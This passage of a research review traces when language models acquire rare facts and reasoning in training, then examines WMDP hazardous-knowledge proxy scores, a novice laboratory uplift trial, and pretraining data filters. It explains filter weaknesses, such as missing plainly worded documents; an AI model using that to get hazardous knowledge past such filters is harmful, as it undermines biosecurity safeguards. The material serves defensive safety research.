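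Part of this gap exists because the high-variability questions were slightly easier to predict. When Su and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the gap fell to 3.7 points. The adjusted gap was 6.9 points on the three science and exam tests but only 0.5 on the other three. Adjusting further for how well the yearly models could answer the questions reduced the overall gap to 1.4 points, with the high-variability group ahead in 22 of 36 cases. The difference in late growth is less certain than the final gap, since it was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for the four model families.

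These results are only indirect evidence about rare facts, because the score measures variation between years, not rarity. If the same parish website carries the Elmsby history every year, the organ builder's name is rare but stable. A sporting event can be common in every year and still vary greatly. The final scores also suggest that high variability is different from rarity, since models ended up better at the high-variability questions, whereas one would expect them to end up worse at rare facts.

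A smaller analysis in the same paper addresses frequency more directly. The researchers counted two- and three-word sequences ending in each correct answer in a 25.7-billion-token sample of OLMo's training data, and compared these counts with how much OLMo 7B's preference for the correct answer grew between 83 billion and 2.46 trillion tokens. Low frequency was the strongest predictor of late growth, but it explained only about 2% of the differences between questions. The variability score explained a further 0.1%. The study also compares one kind of benchmark question with another, so it can't show whether rare facts arrive after reasoning.

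### What later training stages add

Much of a modern model's skill at mathematics comes after the main pretraining run. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 7B version of Olmo 3 at the end of each pretraining stage:

| Test | After the main run | After midtraining | After training on long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
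| MMLU | 62.3 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

Midtraining used less than 2% of the tokens but more than doubled the mathematics score, while general question answering improved by only 2.8 points. The developers designed this stage to have such an effect and included worked reasoning in its data, so different midtraining data might shift the balance towards facts. The question-answering score is also a broad average, which makes it a weak measure of whether the model knows rare facts.

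After pretraining, the developers trained Olmo 3 Think on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can mostly check. Their comparison of finished models includes PopQA, which makes it possible to set rare-fact recall beside hard reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles:

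| Model | AIME 2024 | ZebraLogic | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.7 | 17.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 15.7 | 24.1 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 70.3 | 69.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.8 | 88.3 | 30.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 4.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 80.6 | 80.1 | 30.9 |

Qwen 3 scored 76 points higher than Gemma 2 on the mathematics competition but almost the same on PopQA. The newer Olmo model reasons far better than its predecessor but recalls fewer obscure facts. That drop may be unrelated to reasoning training, because the two have different base models. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight decline in their base models' general knowledge to a greater emphasis on science, mathematics and code.

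The distilled DeepSeek model allows a better comparison because it shares its pretraining with the Qwen 2.5 model in the table. DeepSeek made it by finetuning the Qwen 2.5 32B base model on reasoning written by a much larger model. It scored 55 points higher than the Qwen 2.5 model in the table on the competition and 1.3 points lower on PopQA. Although the distilled model had no reinforcement learning of its own, this is good evidence that training after pretraining can greatly improve reasoning while adding almost no rare knowledge. This is expected, since few mathematics problems mention obscure people or places.

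It is less clear how much of this reasoning ability is new. Allen-Zhu cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it could already produce, although prolonged training can add new ones. In his own earlier experiments, a model pretrained only on error-free solutions to mathematics problems could not learn to correct its mistakes through short finetuning, and needed roughly as much further training as the original pretraining. If reinforcement learning mainly draws out existing skills, those skills arrived earlier than a test of the base model would suggest. The same uncertainty applies to facts that a model stores but can't easily recall.

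Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning can help with those facts too. Elhelo and colleagues found a possible reason. They disabled small sets of components that a model needed to answer a question about one fact in one format. The model's direct answers became much worse, but letting it reason first largely restored them, apparently by using components that it normally uses for other formats. The flat PopQA scores suggest that models of around 30 billion parameters have not stored many of the obscure facts in that test. If so, reasoning has little to recover.

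### Whether existing knowledge speeds up learning

A model might learn rare facts late because it first needs other knowledge to connect them to. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* by continuing the pretraining of small GPT-2, Llama and Phi models on invented biographical details, some about subjects the models already knew something about and others about entirely new subjects. They checked whether the start of the right answer was among the model's ten most probable next tokens. Throughout training, the models did better on familiar subjects. They also did better on subjects that appeared more often in the new text.

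Ou and colleagues then looked at circuits, the sets of connections that account for most of a model's performance on a kind of fact. They tested circuits found for facts of one frequency on facts of another. The results suggested that recall of rare facts was limited by the model's stored information about the subject rather than by the circuits themselves. This fits the biography experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, in which all facts share one route from a name to its attributes.

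The benefit of familiarity may be smaller with real text. In the Wikipedia experiments by Mousavi and colleagues, recall improved about as much for infrequent subjects as for frequent ones, although none of the subjects was entirely new to the models.

The finetuning experiment in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* shows a larger advantage of a different kind. Before training Llama 3.1 8B on 800 medical terms and their identifier codes, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was correct. The model learned these codes in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the rest. It needed only 1.0 when at least 10% of the sampled answers had been correct. By the end of training, it had learned 98.4% of the codes for which it had latent knowledge and 69.7% of the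 others.

In this case the head start came from a faint memory of the same fact rather than from knowledge of related facts. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers checked whether learning some facts helps with others. They trained the model on 400 codes for genetics terms and tested it on 379 others it had not known beforehand. Over 20 passes, it gave the right answer at some point for only 5.8% of these. The codes are essentially arbitrary numbers, so learning one reveals little about another. Related knowledge should help more where facts follow from one another, as they often do in science.

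Both studies trained models that had already finished pretraining. They show that a model's existing knowledge affects what it learns next, but they can't show that a model in its first pretraining run has to learn common facts before rare ones.

### Order and dependence

Reasoning and rare knowledge both develop gradually, so they overlap for much of a training run. In the earlier illustration based on how often scholarly concepts appear, a model has learned about 13% of the facts it will ever learn by 8% of the way through the run, and 27% by 20%. In a run of 5 trillion tokens, those points are 400 billion and 1 trillion tokens, when the 32B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, respectively, began to compare countries by their true size. On this rough estimate, the models would already have learned many less common facts by then, but not most of the long tail. They would have learned simple logic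 and copying well before then, and would learn competition mathematics after nearly all of the long tail.

Even if models consistently learned one ability before another, that would not prove that the second depends on the first. Liu, Sun and colleagues built some tasks by combining simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 22 of 76 cases, models passed the combined task before at least one of its parts.

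There is fairly strong evidence that models don't need general reasoning to learn rare facts. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model only on biographies, and it learned the facts in them without any other text that could teach it arithmetic or logic. It did need a way to link names to attributes, and a model trained on natural text also needs enough command of language to recognise the same fact in different words. Once a model has these abilities, further gains in general ability don't seem to help it learn more from each exposure to a fact, since later OLMo checkpoints gained no more per exposure than earlier ones.

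Reasoning matters more for using a rare fact than for learning it. Suppose one document says that the same man built the organs in Elmsby and a neighbouring village, and another names only the builder of the neighbouring village's organ. A model could store both statements and still fail to name the builder of the Elmsby organ, because the answer requires the kind of two-step inference that the 8B models did so poorly on. A test that requires this inference may date the knowledge much later than a test of each statement separately, and reasoning training after pretraining could suddenly improve the model's score without teaching it any new facts.

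## What tests show about hazardous knowledge across training

Test design matters even more when the knowledge is hazardous, because researchers most want to ask about the details an attacker needs, and publishing those questions would help attackers. Much of the published work therefore relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge.

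### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. An earlier announcement from the Center for AI Safety, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, listed 4,157, which explains why later papers give different totals. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

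The writers started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and the points where a language model might help. They then ranked knowledge by hazard, from general science that any student should be able to learn to information that would directly help someone carry out an attack. The questions come from the expert knowledge in between, which leads up to hazardous information, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. In biology, this includes the history of biological weapons and the viral vectors used in gene therapy. Finally, the team removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls.

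According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The date when a model passes WMDP is therefore at best the date when it has the expert background. The hazardous details are presumably scarcer in public text, so a model should learn them later or not at all, but this is an inference from how models learn ordinary facts.

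Large models now do well on the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four open models scores of 78.1–86.4% in biology and 64.6–76.5% in chemistry. Two of the four, Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder, are specialised for programming, so models seem to pick up this knowledge from general training text whether or not the developer wants them to. The scores don't show when in training the models learned it.

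### How the scores can mislead about timing

A multiple-choice score reflects both knowledge of the subject and skill at taking tests, which a model can acquire at different times. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that learned only this habit during training could therefore gain 21 points without learning any biology.

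To find questions with clues to the answer in their options, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50.1% and 54.7%. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. The researchers discarded those 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust subset.

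Some of the discarded questions may have been valid. If only one option is a true statement, a model that knows the biology can pick it without seeing the question. The robust subset may also still contain clues that these models missed. Even so, discarding the 405 questions makes a large difference. An unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered 73.3% of the discarded questions correctly but only 43.2% of the robust ones.

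They also made a cloze subset of 1,076 questions. They used another model to identify the 197 questions that only make sense with the options visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and left them out.

Cloze scoring also avoids the sudden jump in scores when a model learns to answer by letter, which happened after about 400 billion tokens in the OLMES tests. If the jump came at the same point in a run of 500 billion tokens, nearly all the visible progress on WMDP scored by letter would come in the last fifth of the run, even if the model had learned the biology much earlier.

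Some of the questions don't test rare or especially dangerous facts. Li and colleagues say that certain laboratory topics in the biology part consist mainly of knowledge that someone with little skill can find through routine online searches. Some questions in the cybersecurity part ask what a piece of code does, so a model may improve on them by getting better at following programs.

### Matching questions to their sources

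Researchers could more easily date when a model learns each answer if they knew which documents teach it, because they could then count exposures. Li and colleagues released collections of documents alongside the benchmark, for use in removing the knowledge from finished models. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked how well the questions match these collections by searching for the longer words from each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared in the relevant collection for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

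Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one document taught something close to the answer. The others matched only because the same word appeared in an unrelated context. From this they estimated that the collection teaches the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

Five matches are far too few to support that estimate, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The researchers also didn't read any biology matches. The fit is probably better there, because the biology collection includes papers that the question writers worked from, according to O'Brien and colleagues. The analysis is a good reason not to treat the cybersecurity part as a test of memory for particular documents, but it provides much less evidence about the biology part.

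### An unfiltered model at two points in training

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered text as the baseline for their filtering experiments. It has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size. They trained it on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed it on another 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing text was new web pages, and most of the rest was academic papers, worked instructions and Wikipedia.

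The team trained only until the model reached about 50% on the public biology questions, so its final score of 52.8% is largely a product of that decision. The subset scores are more informative. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the web page for the released model from a nonprofit research group, gives them for both stages:

| Test | After 500 billion tokens | After annealing |
|---|---|---|
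| WMDP biology, robust subset | 38.2% | 43.0% |
| WMDP biology, cloze subset | 36.1% | 36.3% |
| MMLU | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 63.0% | 47.1% |

After annealing, the model answered about 41 more questions correctly on the robust subset and three more on the cloze subset. If we assume that the model either has learned an answer or guesses at random, the share of answers it has learned is (score − 25%) ÷ 75%. By this estimate, the share rose from 18% to 24% on the robust subset and stayed at about 15% on the cloze subset.

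Annealing may have mostly improved the model's test-taking, since the instruction data included many multiple-choice questions. But annealing also supplied more than 11 billion tokens of academic papers, so the model may have learned some biology that the cloze test missed. Annealing made the model worse at continuing some kinds of plain text, as the large fall on LAMBADA shows, and this could have lowered its cloze score and hidden a gain in knowledge. On tests of this size, chance alone typically shifts a score by about 1.5 percentage points.

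O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format was holding back the finished model. They finetuned it on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained terms from their list of biological keywords. Its robust score rose by only 2.1 points, so the format was no longer much of an obstacle by the end of annealing. They did not run this test on the earlier checkpoint, where the format could have mattered more.

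### Scores at successive checkpoints

Two checkpoints are not enough to show when the model learned the material. EleutherAI has released 101 checkpoints from the main stage and 11 from annealing, or about one every 5 billion tokens if they are evenly spaced. Anyone with modest computing resources could test them, but no one appears to have published WMDP scores across these checkpoints, or across those of OLMo or Pythia.

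Developers do test models for hazardous capabilities during training, but no comparable series from them seems to be public either. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that many details of such evaluations remain private. Claims about when models learn hazardous knowledge therefore rest on experiments with ordinary facts and on comparisons between finished models. O'Brien and colleagues provide such a comparison for the biology questions:

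| Model | All questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B baseline | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |

The baseline's robust score is slightly higher here than in the previous table because the paper reports several values for it, which differ by up to five questions.

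All the other models trained on far more text. OLMo 2 7B is about the same size as the baseline but scored 15 points higher on the robust subset and almost 7 points higher on the cloze subset. A model of this size can evidently learn more proxy knowledge than the baseline did in 550 billion tokens, although better data and training settings probably explain part of the gap.

The choice of test can also change how models rank. Gemma 3 4B beat the baseline by 9 points on the robust subset but was level with it on the cloze subset. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better than Tulu 3 8B when choosing answers by letter, but worse in the cloze format. The choice of format could therefore also affect estimates of when a single model learned the subject.

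Developers publish checkpoint scores for ordinary knowledge. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes tests of 54 checkpoints between 40 billion and 4.19 trillion tokens. The average MMLU score was 26.4% over the first five checkpoints, 48.3% around one trillion tokens, 56.9% around 2.5 trillion and 59.5% over the last five. About two thirds of the improvement came in the first quarter of the run. WMDP scores should rise later because WMDP covers more specialised material than most of MMLU, but this is an inference.

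### Forecasts from early checkpoints and small models

If developers could predict a model's final knowledge from an early checkpoint or a smaller model, they could change the training data or prepare safeguards before finishing the run. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (April 2023), Biderman and colleagues studied this problem for text that models memorise word for word. Hazardous knowledge is harder to forecast in at least one way. Researchers can check for memorisation by looking for an exact passage, whereas a model can learn a fact from many differently worded documents without memorising any of them.

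A simple forecast can work fairly well for an average score. Between 1 and 2.5 trillion tokens, the MMLU score in *ZGCM-1* rose by about 22 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If it had continued at that rate, the last five checkpoints would have averaged about 61.4%, two points above the actual figure.

But an accurate forecast of the average is little help in predicting whether a model has learned rare facts. Common knowledge dominates such averages, as it does the loss, so a score can level off while the model is still learning rare facts. Whether a model will learn a particular fact is harder still to predict, even from the number of documents that mention it.

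Single checkpoints are also noisy. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models benefit from training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. The researchers estimated the benefit for 12 combinations of model size and data, first from the checkpoint at step 10,000 alone and then from the average of six checkpoints up to that step. On a grammar test, half of the estimates changed sign. For one model with 500 million parameters, an apparent gain of 2.9 points became a loss of 0.3. Estimates based on an average of several other tasks were much more stable, and none changed sign. A forecast of hazardous knowledge should likewise use several neighbouring checkpoints and more than one test.

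Two checkpoints with the same score may also respond very differently to further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 checkpoints taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both answered 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the best score was 8.5% for the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% for the later one.

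Something similar probably happens with facts, since the model in the medical-code experiment learned codes faster when it already had latent knowledge of them. A developer might therefore learn more from briefly training a checkpoint on proxy material and measuring how fast its score rises than from testing it without that training.

If hazardous facts have a sharp size threshold like the one in the biography experiments, forecasts from small models could also fail, because every model in a series could score no better than guessing even when the next size up would succeed. Even if the overall score rose gradually with model size, the rarest facts could still be missing from every small model.

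The forecaster also needs to know what text the model has yet to train on. OLMo 2's score on everyday procedures more than doubled during midtraining, which extrapolating from the main run would not have predicted. Usually only the developer knows the data schedule. For these reasons, a high proxy score at an early checkpoint is a useful warning, but a low score is only weak evidence that the finished model will lack hazardous knowledge.

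### How rare hazardous knowledge is

Textbook background, such as how viruses reproduce or how the immune system works, is common in school materials, encyclopedias and health websites. OLMo 7B learned most common English facts early in training, so a model of that size probably learns much of this background early too, though this is inferred from OLMo's learning of other facts.

O'Brien and colleagues' filters give a rough measure of how much text covers more specialised subjects. Their list of technical terms flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training set, or about 35 million. The list was deliberately broad, and many of those documents probably concern ordinary medicine or biology. A trained classifier then checked the flagged documents and removed only those it scored as more likely than not to be relevant, which made up 0.94% of the total, or nearly 4 million.

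Text that states a particular expert fact is much scarcer. The biology collection released with WMDP contains 24,453 papers, or about 150 million tokens. If each paper appeared once in the baseline's training data, the collection would make up about 0.03% of that data. Many documents may therefore cover the general subject while only a few state any given fact within it, as is typical of long-tail knowledge.

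The earlier estimates for a seven-billion-parameter model put the threshold for recall at about one mention every 20 billion tokens, or 25 mentions in a run of 500 billion tokens. An expert fact that has spread into reviews, lecture notes and news reports could easily reach 25 mentions. A fact stated in only one paper would not, unless developers repeated the paper many times. This assumes that models learn hazardous facts as easily as other facts of the same frequency. No experiment described here has tested that assumption, and technical facts may need more background than a person's birthplace does.

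The data schedule may matter as much as the number of mentions. Academic papers made up 23% of the baseline's annealing text, whereas the main stage used only web pages. If papers were the main source of expert facts, the model should have learned many of those facts in the last 9% of training, but the flat cloze score gives no sign of this. The model may already have learned the more common facts from the web, and one or two exposures in annealing may have been too few to teach it the others. But the model did learn something from text on these subjects, since versions trained on filtered data scored close to guessing on the same questions.

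The most hazardous details are probably even rarer, because journals, governments and the experts who know them have reasons not to publish them. Counting how often these details appear would require a list of them, which would be unsafe to make public.

### Unwritten skill and practical help

An attacker would also need practical skill that is seldom written down. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little relevant experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Three formed a core sequence related to working with viruses.

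The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

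Only four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help more with growing cells, the most basic of the three core tasks. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

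The trial also showed signs of a more general benefit. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more participants succeeded with model access than without it. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that model access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion.

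The participants' records suggest why high test scores did not lead to success. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got specific details wrong in a task that required analysing genetic sequences. In that task, people using models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but requested the right materials about as often as people not using them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to describe in writing.

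The trial measured how much models helped novices beyond what the internet already offered, rather than how much the models knew. Learning a fact that a novice can easily look up raises a model's WMDP score but helps the novice little. Newer models may help more than those from mid-2025, especially if they make fewer errors in the difficult steps or can correct a user's technique from images. Those abilities could improve long after a model has learned most of the facts in the benchmark, so even a complete series of WMDP scores would not show when a model became useful to a novice.

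## How filtering training data delays or prevents learning

Data filtering reduces how often a model sees a subject during training. If the filter removes every document that states a fact, the model can't memorise that fact from its training text, however long it trains. In practice some documents get through, so the model may still learn the fact, but later in training or only if it is larger. The length of the delay depends mainly on how much of the relevant text the filter catches.

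### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter that used little enough compute to run on more than 400 million documents. Its first stage uses only a text search, flagging any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list of terms, Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidates from about 15,000 of the biology papers released with WMDP, then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers.

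The second stage is a classifier, a small network that estimates the probability that a flagged document covers the targeted material. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other forms. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and one high-scoring piece is enough to remove the whole document.

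The keyword list flagged 8.42% of documents in the main training set, but the list and classifier together removed only 0.94%, with the classifier's threshold at 50%. In the annealing set, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%, even with a very cautious threshold of about 1%. The researchers replaced the documents removed from the annealing set with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science content roughly constant.

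Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. Using the classifier only on the annealing data reduced this to 0.61%. Having Llama label and write examples for the classifier took about two thirds of the 0.83%. This only has to be done once, so the percentage should be smaller for a larger training run.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each version of the data, for 550 billion tokens each time:

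| Filter in the main stage | Filter in annealing | WMDP biology, robust subset | WMDP biology, cloze subset | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
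| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

In the cloze format, every filtered model scored within two points of the 25% expected from guessing. On the robust subset, they scored 9 to 12 points above that level, perhaps because some questions still contain clues or because recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions helped a filtered model as little as it helped the unfiltered one, so unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

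Each filter was tested in only one training run, and the differences between the four are too small to rank them. The higher averages on general tests are weak evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of the largest increase came from LAMBADA, the word-prediction test on which the unfiltered model had lost 16 points during annealing.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They first compared several classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines filter recall (the share of targeted text caught) with precision (the share of flagged text that is a target). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the prohibited content, scored highest at 0.96. It was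 too expensive to run on a whole pretraining set, so they used a much smaller finetuned model that scored 0.94. They then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents.

Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure it as a share of the margin above chance:

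reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

This is a sensible way to measure knowledge, but it can make a small change sound large. The score fell by 2.9 percentage points, about 9% of its original value, and the unfiltered model had scored only 8.7 points above chance. By the same measure, the two main filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested removed 42% and 46% of the margin above chance on the full set of biology questions.

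Scores on general knowledge, school and college science, code and prose did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter thresholds and falling at others.

The researchers also tried a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the large prompted one. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem was their test documents, which were answers Claude had written to harmless and harmful exam questions and which differ from real web pages. A high F1 score on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence about how much real text a filter catches.

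### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Many documents touch on a subject only briefly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models they trained were too small to show dangerous abilities. About 77% of the documents in their collection of educational web pages contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

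Token filtering targets the passages themselves. Rathi and Radford tested two versions:

- Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The model can still use them as context for later words.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes it.

The researchers found the medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often describe. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that it covered whole phrases. Labelling the full training set this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier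 uses the words on both sides of each token, which helps with words such as "virus" that have a medical and a computing sense.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using filtering that aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of other subjects, including biology and other sciences. In a comparison of 521-million-parameter models, they removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. When token and document filtering worsened predictions of medical text equally, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less than document filtering did.

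At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. After token filtering, models answered everyday health questions correctly about a twentieth to a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their biology scores dipped slightly, but their scores in subjects further from medicine did not.

Filtering has to start early to be this effective. When the researchers left medical text in for the first 40% of training, the filter became about ten times less effective, even though the model had the remaining 60% to forget what it had learned. Isolated facts may fade in that time, but a broad subject like medicine shares much of its vocabulary and background with text the filter leaves in, which probably helps the model retain it.

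### Reading compute slowdown from a curve

Rathi and Radford summarise the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. Suppose that unfiltered models of increasing size have the following losses on medical text (the numbers are invented):

| Training compute (arbitrary units) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on medical text | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 |

A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.40. This lies between the unfiltered losses at 10 and 100 units. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a straight line between those two points reaches 3.40 at about 35 units. The slowdown is then

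compute slowdown = compute of the filtered model ÷ compute at which an unfiltered model has the same loss = 1,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 29

At 1.8 billion parameters, the measured slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

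The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less certain than the first because it seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size when developers balance size and data in the usual way, so the largest unfiltered model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. It is safer to treat the slowdown as "very large". The curves are also shallow, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large ratio of compute. In the invented example, a loss only 16% higher corresponds to a 29-fold slowdown.

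### From filter recall to delay

A simple calculation shows why a filter that misses only a little text can still cause a long delay. The keyword list caught 98% of the targeted documents in tests by O'Brien and colleagues. Suppose a filter removes 98% of the documents that state a certain fact. One exposure in 50 remains. If the model needs 40 exposures and would normally get them within 100 billion tokens, it now needs five trillion. In general,

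data needed with the filter = data needed without it ÷ (1 − filter recall)

Compute is proportional to model size times the number of tokens. If the model's size stays the same, 50 times the data takes 50 times the compute. But developers usually make the model larger as they add data, to get the best results for their money. If size grows in step with data, compute grows by 50 × 50, or 2,500 times:

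| Filter recall | Exposures left | Data needed | Compute needed if size grows with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 98% | 1 in 50 | 50 times | 2,500 times |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

This calculation is idealised because it assumes that a model always needs the same number of exposures, whereas larger models learn more from each one. Under the scaling rule from the biography experiments, a model about 30 times larger can learn facts that are 50 times rarer. If the training data grew by the same factor as the model, this would take about 900 times the compute instead of 2,500.

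The calculation also assumes that the filter misses documents at random, so every fact loses the same share of its mentions. A real filter is more likely to miss certain kinds of text, such as documents that describe a technique in everyday words. In the extreme case, a filter with 98% recall would remove every mention of most facts and leave every mention of a few. The model would then learn only those few facts, as early as it would have without the filter.

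Even if a filter misses documents at random, its effect varies from fact to fact. If 25 documents state a fact, a filter with 98% recall has about a 60% chance of removing all of them. If 100 documents state it, the chance falls to about 13%. When every such document is removed, the model can learn the fact only from new text, not from repeated training on the filtered text.

### When forgetting turns delay into absence

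The calculation so far assumes that exposures add up no matter how far apart they are. If the model forgets between exposures, filtering can prevent it from learning a fact as well as delay it. In the earlier example based on the OLMo experiment, the gain from one exposure fades completely after about 105 billion tokens. If a fact appears every 5 billion tokens in the original data, a filter with 98% recall increases that interval to 250 billion. Each gain then disappears long before the next exposure, so the model never learns the fact.

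Filtering can also prevent the model from learning a more common fact. In the same example, the builder of the famous cathedral organ was named once every billion tokens before filtering, and the model gave the name a probability of about 0.4. After filtering, the name appears once every 50 billion tokens. This interval is still within the threshold, but the overlapping gains now equal only 1.1 fresh exposures instead of 12, and the probability stays below 0.002. Training for 50 times as long does not help, because the gap between exposures is still 50 billion tokens.

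The example shows that the compute estimates above could be too low for a model of fixed size. For some facts, no amount of extra training on similar text would be enough. But the forgetting curve is uncertain over such long gaps, so the example doesn't give a reliable estimate of the recall level at which a fact disappears.

### Why the gap grows with scale

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown from filtering increased with model size for both document and token filtering. This means the slowdown doesn't depend only on filter recall, since it would then be the same for small and large models.

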